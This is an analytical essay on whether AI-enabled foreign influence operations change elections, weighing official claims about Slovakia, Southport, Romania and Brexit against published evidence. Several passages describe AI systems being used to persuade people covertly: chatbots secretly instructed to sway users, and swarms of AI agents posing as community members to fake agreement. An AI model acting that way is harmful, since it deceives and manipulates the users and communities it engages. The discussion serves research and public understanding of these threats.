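In most respects the test favored the persuader. The researchers controlled a chatbot that people had learned to trust, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. A foreign operator with new accounts on X has neither advantage. But the study covered a single policy that few people feel strongly about, and the chatbot could raise it at most once per conversation. The study doesn't show what an operator could do without that limit on a subject that makes people angrier.

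Running an AI model is too cheap for its cost to hold operators back. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) put the cost at about five cents a conversation. It estimated that campaigns pay about $100 for each voter they persuade with advertising, assuming that one ad viewing in two thousand changes a mind. Ten thousand AI conversations would therefore cost about $500, but an operator would first have to find ten thousand people willing to have them.

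### The Russian accounts of 2016

The best evidence on a real operation predates generative AI. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Americans several times during the 2016 presidential campaign. They also collected, with permission, the posts of every account each person followed. They could then identify posts from the Russian troll farm and check whether people who received more of them changed their views.

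The researchers estimate that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the campaign's Russian posts in their feeds during the eight months before the vote, but 1% of users received 70% of those posts, and 10% received 98%. In the last month, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already supported its preferred candidate.

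Eady's team found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. The estimated effect on the vote was 0.18 points against Trump, with a range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favour. The largest effect in his favour is about the size of his 0.77-point win in Wisconsin. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even an effect that large among users would have moved the national vote by less than 0.2 points, unless those users also influenced other people.

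The researchers could not randomly assign voters to see Russian propaganda, so other differences between heavily and lightly exposed people could have hidden an effect. They knew which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. The most heavily exposed 1% of the 1,496 people studied amounted to only about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a strong effect on a few unusual people.

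It also covered only Twitter posts. The Russian operation on Facebook was larger, and the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from the Clinton campaign reached the public through ordinary news coverage. A leak of genuine documents could affect an election even if trolls achieve nothing.

With AI, an operator could now write far more posts, in better English. That would not change who follows whom, and most of the Russian posts of 2016 reached people because an account they already followed had shared them.

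### When people doubt what is real

The reaction to an influence operation can also do damage. Eady's team suggests that Russia may have achieved most in 2016 by convincing Americans that its campaign had worked, which led many to question the result. The Internet Research Agency seems to have had the same idea when it boasted of deciding the 2018 midterms. An exaggerated warning from a Western official could help an operator in the same way, with no extra work on the operator's part.

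The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once people know that fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term. According to the Brennan Center's account of their theory, false denials become more believable as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was made with AI.

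Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories fake. Their five survey experiments gave more than 15,000 Americans reports of politicians' scandals and varied the politician's response. A false denial might help a politician by making people unsure what is true, or by rallying supporters against the media and the other party. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, reports that politicians who falsely called a true story fake kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, and that this worked on voters of different parties. In one experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain.

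The denials worked less well when the scandal came with video, presumably because video was hard to fake. As convincing AI video becomes common, politicians may find it as easy to deny a video as a written report. The experiments also measured support for a politician after a single report, whereas a real scandal lasts for weeks and brings out witnesses and documents.

There is less direct evidence on trust in general. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick reported an experiment in which about 2,000 British adults watched versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave people uncertain than to fool them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. But the experiment measured trust straight after one video, so it can't show whether years of occasional fakes, and warnings about them, wear down trust in the news more broadly.

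Some doubt is sensible when fakes are common, but the 2026 debating study suggests that people who become more suspicious don't necessarily get better at telling true from false. If people doubt everything equally, they will catch more fakes but also reject more genuine recordings. The false rumours about Mark Matlock came from this kind of doubt.

### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They said AI might increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality or tailor it better to each reader, but that none of these changes would make much difference. In 2025, Simon and Altay extended the argument to elections, stressing that voters are hard to persuade by any means. Each of these claims can now be compared with experimental results.

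One argument is that a small minority reads most misinformation and already has more than it can use, so extra supply finds few new readers. The evidence supports this well. Russian posts in 2016 also mainly reached a small minority, and most of the AI-assisted operations that companies and researchers have exposed struggled to find an audience.

On quality, they argue that propagandists could already make convincing material and that people share false stories because they like what the stories say, not because the stories are well made. This holds for articles, since GPT-3 roughly matched human propaganda without surpassing it, and for most election fakes, which an actor or an editor could have produced cheaply. It doesn't hold for conversation. No propaganda agency could afford a trained debater for every voter, so a model that debates as well as one gives propagandists a new capability.

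The sceptics were most clearly right about personalisation. In the largest experiment, tailoring messages to each person made them less than half a point more persuasive. Officials have worried about this kind of propaganda, including McCallum and Metreweli in late 2026.

In experiments, people change their minds quite readily when they spend ten minutes on an argument. Voters are hard to persuade mostly because they rarely spend that long on one, they hear many other arguments, and the effect wears off. They would become easier to persuade if they began to spend a lot of time discussing politics with AI systems that someone had secretly instructed to sway them.

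*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is the main reply to the sceptics. It describes coordinated groups of AI agents that join online communities, imitate how people behave there and create a false impression of agreement. One operator, without a troll farm's staff, could run a swarm of thousands that adjusts its tactics as it learns what works. On this view, swarms add fake members to people's online communities, so the sceptics are wrong to treat AI only as a way to produce more articles for the same few readers.

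A fake crowd could matter even if no single message persuades anyone, since people also judge what is normal by what others seem to think. None of the experiments described here tested this effect, so they neither support nor refute the argument. Its technical part has become much more plausible since Schroeder's team first wrote. The agents behind the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns of 2026 were crude, but they already coordinated their messages. Schroeder's team accepts that the eventual impact is uncertain.

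A swarm makes up for an operator's lack of staff, but it doesn't by itself bring an audience. On a national platform, a thousand new accounts can talk mostly to one another, as Spamouflage's did for years. The danger is greater in small communities. In a local Facebook group where only thirty people ever post, fifteen patient, friendly fake members could make their view look like the majority's without any of them having a large following.

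## Where have official claims gone further than the published evidence?

Officials' warnings about interference are usually based on a real event, such as a fake recording or hidden payments to influencers. They go beyond the published evidence mostly in their claims about who was responsible or whether the interference changed anything. In the most serious case, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election after reading intelligence files that did not prove which state, if any, had helped the leading candidate. In Britain in October 2026, by contrast, the head of MI5 warned against making too much of something the prime minister had said.

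| Case | The claim | What the published evidence supports | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2023 | A deepfake swung the election | Someone released a fake recording two days before the vote | Effect and attribution |
| Southport, 2024 | State-linked accounts spread falsehoods during the riots | Russian state media repeated a rumour that was already circulating | Attribution |
| Romania, 2024 | A foreign state backed a candidate who used AI | Hidden payments and coordinated TikTok accounts | Attribution, use of AI and effect |
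| McCallum, 2025 | States use AI to manipulate elections | Russian, Iranian and probably Chinese operators have tried | Effect |
| Brexit vote, claim made in 2026 | Russia interfered | Russian media, trolls and bots took part | Effect, if the claim implies one |

### Slovakia: a recording in the last two days

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio clip began spreading on Facebook and Telegram. In it Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a newspaper journalist how to rig the vote, partly by buying the votes of Roma people. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse found signs that it was AI-generated. Slovakia has a campaign silence just before polling day, which made the clip harder to answer. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had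 promised to stop sending weapons to Ukraine.

Journalists and politicians in other countries soon cited Slovakia's election as the first that a deepfake had swung. Security services made this claim much less prominently. The Slovak foreign ministry protested to Russia about interference, but its complaint concerned a public statement by Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accusing the United States of meddling in the vote.

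In 2024 Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed the story in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an essay in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They argued that many Slovak voters were already receptive to pro-Russian messages, that trust in the media and democratic institutions had been falling, and that the country's own politicians had helped to spread and legitimise disinformation. In their view, years of similar material had already prepared the people the clip reached. They also noted that outsiders can't see how far a recording travels on encrypted messaging apps.

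The margin also counts against the claim. Smer won 22.9% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18.0%, a difference of about 148,000 votes. To change which party finished ahead, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 of Progressive Slovakia's supporters, roughly one in eight, directly to Smer, or persuade twice as many to stay at home. Committed supporters are the people least likely to believe such an accusation against their own leader, although undecided voters might have believed it.

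Some polls before the vote showed the two parties level or Progressive Slovakia ahead, and people who think the deepfake was powerful cite these as evidence. But exit polls also put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and pollsters conduct those after people have voted, when anyone the clip had persuaded would have said so. The exit polls were therefore wrong for some other reason, such as Smer voters being less willing to talk to pollsters, which could also explain the error in the earlier polls.

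None of this rules out a small effect, and nobody has publicly established who made the recording. A politician who says that Russia used a deepfake to swing the Slovak election has good evidence that somebody used AI to deceive voters, but no proof that Russia was responsible or that the recording changed the result.

### Southport: a false name and an old YouTube channel

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, posts on X gave a false name for the attacker and falsely described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. A website called Channel3 Now presented the same claim as news. He was born in Cardiff. The next evening rioters attacked police outside a local mosque, and over the following week the disorder spread to other towns.

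On 5 August the prime minister's spokesman said that bots were amplifying some of the disinformation online and that this activity could be linked to states. His claim was about the spread of the rumour, not its origin, and the government published no account names or numbers to support it. Others went further and suggested that Channel3 Now was a Russian operation, partly because its YouTube channel contained old videos in Russian.

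The BBC traced the site to people in Pakistan and North America who seemed to run it to make money from crime news, and found no evidence that the Russian state was behind it. One of them said the business had bought an old Russian-language YouTube channel about car rallies and renamed it. Pakistani police arrested a freelance web developer in Lahore who had worked on the story, but a court freed him after investigators found that he had copied the claim from social media.

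The false name was already spreading when the site published it. By the next day, posts on X stating or speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, a migrant or a foreigner had received at least 27 million impressions, according to Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation. Russian state media repeated the false name, exploiting a British rumour much as the Internet Research Agency exploited American arguments in 2016.

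His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, reported in May 2025 that it had found no conclusive or compelling evidence that any specific group or network had planned and coordinated the disorder. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee said a lack of official information after the killings had allowed rumours to spread. The police could not at first name the suspect because of his age. In July 2025 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee blamed social media companies whose business models reward engaging content, whether or not it is true.

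These inquiries looked mainly at policing and platforms and were not searches for Russian agents. But an official later told MPs that her department had no specific indicators of foreign interference at the time. McCallum mentioned Russian trolls in connection with the disorder as late as October 2026. Public evidence supports him if he meant that they joined in.

AI played a smaller part than some accounts suggested. The X account Europe Invasion posted an AI-made picture, viewed about 900,000 times, of bearded men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one waving a knife, behind a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. The picture may have made some people angrier, but the most damaging falsehood was a name and a claim about a boat, which anyone could have written without AI.

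The evidence of an effect is stronger for Southport than for the Slovak case. Posts falsely identified the attacker as a Muslim asylum seeker, and a day later a crowd gathered outside a mosque. The rumour gave people who believed it an obvious reason to choose that target. It is much harder to say how many would have rioted without the rumour, since some had older grievances about immigration and others simply joined in.

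### Romania: an annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had mostly polled in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount, according to International IDEA's *Romania* (2024). Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified files from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round.

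Iohannis said that day that the reports had revealed that Georgescu's campaign "was supported by a foreign state with interests contrary to Romania's", according to Arab Times' *Romania's top court annuls the 1st round of presidential election*. He stated this as fact. The court made a different finding, that Georgescu had used "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence", according to *Romania* (2024) by OSW, a Polish research institute.

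#### What was in the files

The agencies had presented their information to the Supreme Council of National Defence, which the president chairs, on 28 November, four days before the court confirmed the result. The council's conclusion was fairly narrow. Romania Insider's *Romanian authorities reveal massive financing for pro-Russian presidential candidate Calin Georgescu* quotes it as saying that there had been cyberattacks intended to influence the election and that a candidate had gained "massive exposure" because TikTok had not marked him as a political candidate.

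Romania's domestic intelligence service, the SRI, reported that one supporter had spent nearly €1 million on the campaign and paid up to €950 for a single repost, according to Euronews (2024). One of the files listed 797 TikTok accounts created in 2016 and recently reactivated to support Georgescu. Another 25,000 became active two weeks before the vote. The agencies also counted 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, which they thought a foreign government had most likely supported.

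There was quite strong evidence of a hidden, paid campaign, but weaker evidence that a foreign state was behind it. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* notes that one document suggested a "state actor" might have orchestrated the accounts, while the agency also thought that "a highly skilled digital marketing firm" was probably behind the campaign. Either would know how to get round TikTok's rules, so the skill the agencies observed is little help in deciding between them. Payments or instructions traced to Moscow would have been more useful evidence.

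The headline of *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), from the national news agency Agerpres, describes Romania as a "target of Russian hybrid actions". That is a judgement about Russia's general behaviour towards the country. It makes Russian involvement in the TikTok campaign more plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) examined each document and found no concrete evidence of Russian state interference or of links between Georgescu and Russia. Brussels Signal is a conservative outlet hostile to the annulment. But DFRLab also wrote in *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) that the Romanian agencies had not provided concrete evidence, and it regularly exposes Russian campaigns and has no such reason to defend Georgescu.

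A total like 85,000 cyberattacks can include the automated probes that any public website receives. The attacks are also a separate issue from the TikTok campaign, which didn't require hacking. A successful attack on the counting system could have changed the result directly, but the recount had just confirmed the result.

#### Who paid

Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) reports that the court contrasted this with the files and added that everyone knows an election campaign costs money. TikTok acknowledged receiving €362,500 from the supporter the SRI had described, Euronews reported, which is well below the SRI's figure but still substantial. The two figures could both be right if the supporter also paid influencers directly. Romanian prosecutors have since pursued a supporter over payments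 to TikTok users.

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for another part of the campaign to the National Liberal Party, a governing party that Iohannis had once led. The party had paid a marketing agency for videos in which influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Commenters named Georgescu under many of the videos. The party had its own candidate and denied that it had meant to help Georgescu.

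One of the declassified files had compared those videos with a Russian campaign in Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. If Snoop's report is right, the videos were at least partly a Romanian party's advertising that had gone badly wrong. Russian operators could still have flooded someone else's videos with comments, and the advertising doesn't explain the reactivated accounts. But the episode does show how easily investigators can mistake a resemblance between campaigns for evidence of who was responsible.

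#### The reference to AI

Dobrescu's summary of the Romanian court's ruling refers twice to the improper or non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but gives no example of anything that AI made. The European Court of Human Rights later summarized the ruling's reasoning in *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*. Its summary says that one candidate's "non-transparent and manipulatory use" of these technologies created a clear inequality with the other candidates, but does not identify a deepfake, a chatbot or a machine-written post.

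The judges may have been thinking of TikTok's recommendation system, which is a form of AI and which they accused one candidate of misusing. That would make the claim plausible, because coordinated accounts can push a video up people's feeds by liking and commenting on it. But the AI would then be TikTok's own system, which handled every candidate's videos. People who saw "artificial intelligence" in news reports of the ruling would probably have imagined fake videos of politicians, but the published ruling contains no evidence of any.

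The court also gave little evidence of an effect on voters. Dobrescu reports that it found voters had been misinformed and their free expression distorted because electoral material lacked the required labels and one candidate had received preferential treatment on social media. These breaches of fair-campaign rules don't show how many of Georgescu's 2.1 million voters would otherwise have chosen somebody else. His online popularity rose shortly before the vote, but a candidate who is winning people over for ordinary reasons will also attract more views.

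Judges in many countries can cancel a vote after serious breaches without proof that the breaches changed the result. The difficulty in Romania was that the evidence for the breaches came from short intelligence notes, which the judges considered within two days of their release and which Georgescu had little chance to challenge.

#### What later inquiries added

*The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog the day after the Romanian court's ruling, called it "extreme and deeply concerning" in a state governed by law. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not base such a decision only on classified intelligence, because nobody outside can verify it. The Romanian judges had relied on a Venice Commission declaration about digital technology and elections.

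Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected it in March 2025. The judges reasoned that the right to free elections in the human rights convention covers parliaments rather than a presidency like Romania's, so they did not assess the intelligence. The European Commission had opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over how it managed election risks in its recommendation systems and political advertising. That case concerns the company's legal duties, so it could end in a large fine without establishing who ran the accounts.

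Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu in September 2025 over an alleged plot against the constitutional order after the annulment, and the prosecutor general blamed a Russian campaign for much of the online activity. This accusation was firmer than anything in the 2024 files, but it gives only the prosecution's side. Georgescu was also charged with fraud in November 2026. According to Teraz.sk's *V Rumunsku obžalovali exkandidáta na prezidenta Georgescua z podvodu* (2026), investigators say he led a group that was active until October 2023, more than a year before the election, so even a conviction would not show who paid for the TikTok campaign.

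Prosecutors also opened a case on the annulment itself in July 2026, after receiving 600 complaints, as Marin (2026) reports in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*. The case concerns the alleged offence rather than a named suspect. In November 2026 AUR, the nationalist party whose leader lost the repeat election in May 2025, published a report of more than 430 pages that makes accusations against the Constitutional Court, according to Antipa (2026) in *AUR prezintă raportul privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*. AUR has an interest in showing that the first election should have stood.

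Four days later Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election, said in reply to AUR that Russian influence had not been the legal ground for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Dan has an interest here because he owes his office to the ruling, but he seems to be right about the law. The court's main reasons were hidden funding, unlabelled advertising and unequal treatment online, and Dobrescu's summary does not mention Russia.

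The files and the ruling in the Romanian case support something close to the claim that a court cancelled an election because a candidate benefited from concealed online campaigning. People abroad often go further and say the court cancelled it because of Russian interference using AI. Barredo Artiguez (2026), in a Spanish constitutional law journal, uses the case to argue that states need a legal framework for annulling elections that digital irregularities have seriously compromised, because such cases may become common. That argument holds even if every irregularity in Romania turns out to be domestic. A framework could also set how much proof a court needs and give the candidate a chance to answer it.

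### Testing McCallum's sentence about elections

In October 2025 McCallum said that state actors "exploit AI to manipulate elections". By then there was plenty of public evidence that states had tried. US intelligence agencies had reported that Russia and Iran were using AI to produce material about the 2024 American election, and OpenAI had reported on an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the election. Less than a month before McCallum spoke, the BBC reported that a Russian-funded network had told its recruits in Moldova to write election propaganda with ChatGPT.

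The evidence for China was a little weaker, since Microsoft judged only that the fake Terry Gou endorsement in Taiwan was probably AI-made. McCallum could therefore have named two countries with confidence, and China with a qualification, without revealing any secrets.

There is less public evidence about Britain. The best example is the set of pro-Kremlin Facebook pages with AI-made images that Stockwell described to MPs. No published evidence links a foreign state to the two fakes that circulated most widely among journalists during the 2024 campaign, which were of Wes Streeting and Luke Akehurst. If McCallum's listeners took him to mean that states were manipulating British elections with AI, only one modest case in the public record supported that.

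The published evidence does not support the word "manipulate" if it means that the operators succeeded. Most of the Iranian posts drew little response, and few people heard the Gou recording. In Moldova the governing pro-European party won despite the propaganda. It might have won by more without it, but nobody has published an estimate of its effect.

JD Vance used the false story about Zelensky's yachts, which a Russian site that had recently begun to use AI helped to spread. This affected public debate, and someone could cite it to defend a stronger reading of the sentence. But the operators probably wrote the story without AI, Vance was not discussing an election, and he might have opposed aid to Ukraine anyway.

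McCallum could have said, "Russia and Iran have used AI to make propaganda about foreign elections, and we have not seen it change a result." The public evidence supports the first half of that sentence, and MI5 is better placed than the public to judge the second. If MI5 had seen AI change a result, he would have had to say something different, and the public would have had good reason to want to know.

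### Brexit: the head of MI5 restrains a claim

In October 2026 Andy Burnham told the podcast *The Rest Is Politics* that on arriving in Downing Street he had asked whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and had received "the clear answer that yes, there was" interference. Self (2026) notes in *Russian attempts to interfere in Brexit vote failed, Foreign Office minister says* that Burnham, who had campaigned to remain, did not say whether the interference had changed the outcome.

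Burnham went further when he explained why he was raising it. He wanted voters in Germany and France to understand that "some of this politics is instigated via our enemies, namely Russia". To instigate something is to start it, so this sounds like a claim that Russia caused some of these views. Many people in all three countries hold them for their own reasons, and the evidence from influence operations mostly shows Russia joining existing arguments.

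Ministers narrowed the claim the next day. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, said that Russia had tried and failed, and that "the result is the result". Downing Street said that Burnham did not think the interference had affected the vote, according to Politics Home's *Andy Burnham Says Brexit Result Was Legitimate Despite Russian Interference* (2026). Burnham told MPs that Russia had tried to interfere in the 2019 general election and that it was "inconceivable that this was the first time".

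The 2019 case is well documented. Russian actors amplified stolen British documents about trade talks with the United States, which Labour then used in its campaign, and the government has since said that Russia almost certainly sought to interfere. The documents were genuine, so the operators needed neither AI nor forgery skills. But "inconceivable" rests on an inference from 2019 to 2016, which supports Burnham's claim less strongly than the direct evidence from 2016 that McCallum would cite the next day.

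McCallum took questions after his annual speech on 13 October. *MI5 chief confirms Russian interference in Brexit referendum* (Black, 2026) reproduces The Independent's report, which has the fullest account of his answer. He said there was "a really important difference between interference attempted and outcome swayed". He confirmed that the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik "came in pretty strongly" around the referendum and that there was some interference by trolls and bots, all of it already on the public record. He agreed with Burnham about 2019.

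He worried that the argument itself would help the trolls. If it went on for another few days, he said, Russian trolls "who didn't appear to do all that much" over the years would be delighted to be on the front page again. He did not want Britain to help its adversaries "by making these trolls look 10ft tall". The Internet Research Agency's boast about the 2018 American midterms supports his concern.

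Reuters reported that in the same session McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one" and said it was escalating its hostile activity while staying below the level that would bring a direct response from NATO. He took sabotage very seriously but thought little of the trolls, presumably because the damage from sabotage, such as a burnt warehouse, is easy to see, and MI5 has found much less evidence that the posts had an effect.

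Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, writes that this was the closest he had seen the head of MI5 come to publicly rebuking a serving prime minister in two decades of working on and off alongside the service. McCallum's words were milder than that suggests, because he agreed with Burnham on every point of fact. But Burnham wanted voters to hear more about Russian interference, and McCallum thought they were in danger of hearing too much.

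*Andy Burnham doubles down on claims about Russian interference in Brexit* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that Burnham repeated his claims in the House of Commons the next day and accused the Conservatives of wanting to look the other way. *On Russia, Brexit and an inability to talk to the public* (Snell, 2026) defends him, arguing that what he said should be uncontroversial. Snell objects that the BBC sought a response from a campaign group with 12 followers on the social network Bluesky. The group called the remarks a "crude attempt" to undermine the result.

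Snell is right on the narrow point that Russia tried to influence the debate in 2016, and a prime minister should be able to say so. But Burnham used the ambiguous word "interference" about a vote that still divides the country. His critics thought he was making a claim about the result, and a minister, a spokesman and the head of MI5 had to explain that he was not.

Some of the government's other claims that autumn had less support. Self reported that Doughty put Russia's yearly budget for disinformation and weakening democracies at £1.5 billion. That figure doesn't show what the money achieves, and it could include openly state-run broadcasters. At the United Nations in September, Burnham had described bots, fake websites and the forged branding of 28 British organisations, claims specific enough for outsiders to check. He then added, "we know that AI will multiply the threat". AI will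 probably multiply the number of fake posts, but "know" is too strong for a forecast about the harm they will do.

McCallum's reassurance also lacked published support. The best-known figure comes from Facebook, which told the Electoral Commission in 2017 that it had found only three referendum adverts from the Internet Research Agency, costing 97 US cents in total and shown about 200 times. Leave won by almost 1.3 million votes, so those adverts plainly did not affect the result. But Facebook had searched only for adverts from accounts it had already linked to the agency, which left out ordinary posts and operators it had never identified. Parliament's intelligence committee found in 2020 that the government had never fully assessed the effect of Russian media and troll accounts on the vote. "Didn't appear to do all that much" is a reasonable reading of what people have found, but neither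 McCallum nor Doughty pointed to a study that had measured the effect.

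## Can secret evidence explain the gap?

Secret evidence could close much of the gap over who ran an operation and whether they used AI, because an agency that has read an operator's messages knows things that nobody can work out from the posts alone. Secret evidence could close much less of the gap over effects, because even a spy inside a troll farm learns only what its staff think they have achieved.

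### What an agency can know but not say

In 2014 hackers from the Dutch intelligence service got into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, and into the security camera that filmed the corridor outside its office. Dutch journalists revealed in 2018 that the service had watched the group attack American government computers and had pictures of the people going in and out. Outside researchers never have evidence that good. But publishing any of the pictures would have revealed to the Russians that their camera had been hacked.

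An agency that quotes one line from a troll farm's internal chat likewise reveals that someone is reading it. Publishing a fact that only a few people knew can do the same damage, even without a quotation. Officials therefore often publish a conclusion without its evidence, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is well founded or a bluff.

Secret sources are more valuable when AI writes the text, because outsiders can rarely prove that a model wrote a given post, even in a campaign as careless as CopyCop. A service with access to an operator's machines would see the model, the instructions and the unpublished drafts. Agencies could therefore honestly say that states use AI far more than the published cases suggest.

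Criminal investigations also keep officials quiet. In the UK government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament Report ‘Russia’* (2020), ministers called it "almost certain" that Russian actors had tried to interfere in the 2019 election by spreading leaked documents, but declined to say more because of an ongoing criminal investigation. More than three years later, in December 2023, the government blamed the theft of the documents on a group run by the FSB, which showed that ministers had not been bluffing.

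After McCallum's 2024 speech, *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the left-wing Morning Star, mocked his claim that Russia and Iran wanted "mayhem" on British streets and remarked that the evidence was "of course, too sensitive to share". By July 2025, courts had convicted five men over the London warehouse fire. When an agency can't discuss an arson case, it can often point to a verdict a year later. Influence operators usually work from Moscow or Tehran and never reach a British court, so the public seldom gets that kind of confirmation.

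### Outsiders see less than they used to

Researchers and journalists used CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, which CrowdTangle lacked. But Meta opened it only to approved researchers at universities and nonprofits, so most newsrooms lost access.

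X ended free access to its data feed in 2023 and asked as much as $42,000 a month for large-scale use. The study of Russian trolls in 2016 depended on collecting posts in bulk, and few university teams could afford to repeat it at those prices. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The US government also dismantled much of its own capacity to find foreign influence operations. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), Lawfare and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describe what happened to the main units:

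| Unit | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Exposed foreign propaganda | Lapsed in December 2024 when Congress did not renew it; its successor closed in April 2025 |
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated covert operations and passed information to platforms | Disbanded in February 2025 |
| Election disinformation staff, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Monitored foreign campaigns about elections | Lost more than a dozen staff; CISA as a whole lost about a third of its workforce |
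| Foreign Malign Influence Center, ODNI | Combined intelligence on influence operations from all agencies | Scaled back from August 2025, with many duties moved to other offices |

The Foreign Malign Influence Center still exists on paper because the law that authorised it forbids formally closing it before 2028, according to Just Security. The Alliance for Securing Democracy called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored interference.

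The Trump administration argued that these units had endangered free speech and become political. The order disbanding the FBI task force promised to end "risks of further weaponization", according to NPR's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump*. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the 2025 reorganisation similarly complained that intelligence had been politicised. Americans have good reason to worry when government officials discuss posts with the companies that can delete them. But Just Security maintains that the center at ODNI did not recommend censoring anyone or tell citizens what to believe, and the government could have addressed the objection by banning contact with platforms while keeping the analysts.

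The channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016 by the November 2026 midterms, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, also described weakening cooperation with states and industry.

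The cuts have left the public with less data and fewer official reports, so it is bound to know less than it did in 2024. A shortage of published American cases is therefore poor evidence that operations have declined. But an agency with fewer analysts also has less secret knowledge, so it is less safe now than in 2024 to assume that Washington knows more than it can say.

AI companies' reports fill part of the hole, though no law obliges the companies to keep publishing them.

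### The case for doubt

Security agencies win money and legal powers by describing threats, and they decide which threats the public hears about. Ministers also have a motive to emphasise foreign threats. The Morning Star suspected that talk of foreign puppetmasters let the government avoid asking why British people had rioted.

The newspaper also cited Iraq. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons that drew on secret intelligence. The official review led by Lord Butler found in 2004 that the dossier had left out warnings about the limits of that intelligence. This omission made readers think the intelligence was firmer than the analysts did, without anyone having to invent a report.

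Agencies can also over-warn honestly, because missing an operation is worse for them than raising a false alarm. Suppose a missed operation would do 20 times as much harm as a needless warning. If p is the probability of an operation, the expected harm is 20p from staying silent and 1 − p from warning. These are equal when p = 1/21, so the agency should warn whenever the probability is above about 5%, the top of the range that the probability yardstick calls a "remote chance". Warnings issued on this basis could be sensible even if most of the events never happened, but they become misleading when people treat them as forecasts.

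Few people go back to check whether the warnings came true. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained, but a warning that deepfakes "might" cause chaos can't be proved wrong. Voters also have trouble telling a warning that prevented an attack from one about an attack that nobody had planned.

Operators can also benefit from exaggeration. In 2024 journalists obtained internal documents from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian contractors behind Doppelganger. Its staff had collected Western reports exposing the campaign and treated them as a sign of success. Secret evidence about effects is weaker when it relies on contractors' reports of their own results, because contractors have a reason to overstate those results to get their contracts renewed.

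These incentives don't always push agencies towards alarm. McCallum told reporters in October 2026 that Russian trolls had not done very much, though a more frightening answer might have helped his budget. American agencies dropped election interference from their 2026 assessment under an administration that disliked the subject. The British agencies' best-documented failure involving elections is that they were too reluctant to look for interference.

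### Six lines of text

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who can see secret material, asked the agencies for written evidence on whether Russia had tried to influence the 2016 referendum. MI5 first sent six lines, which referred to academic studies. The committee concluded in *Russia* (2020) that the government "had not seen or sought evidence of successful interference" in British democratic processes.

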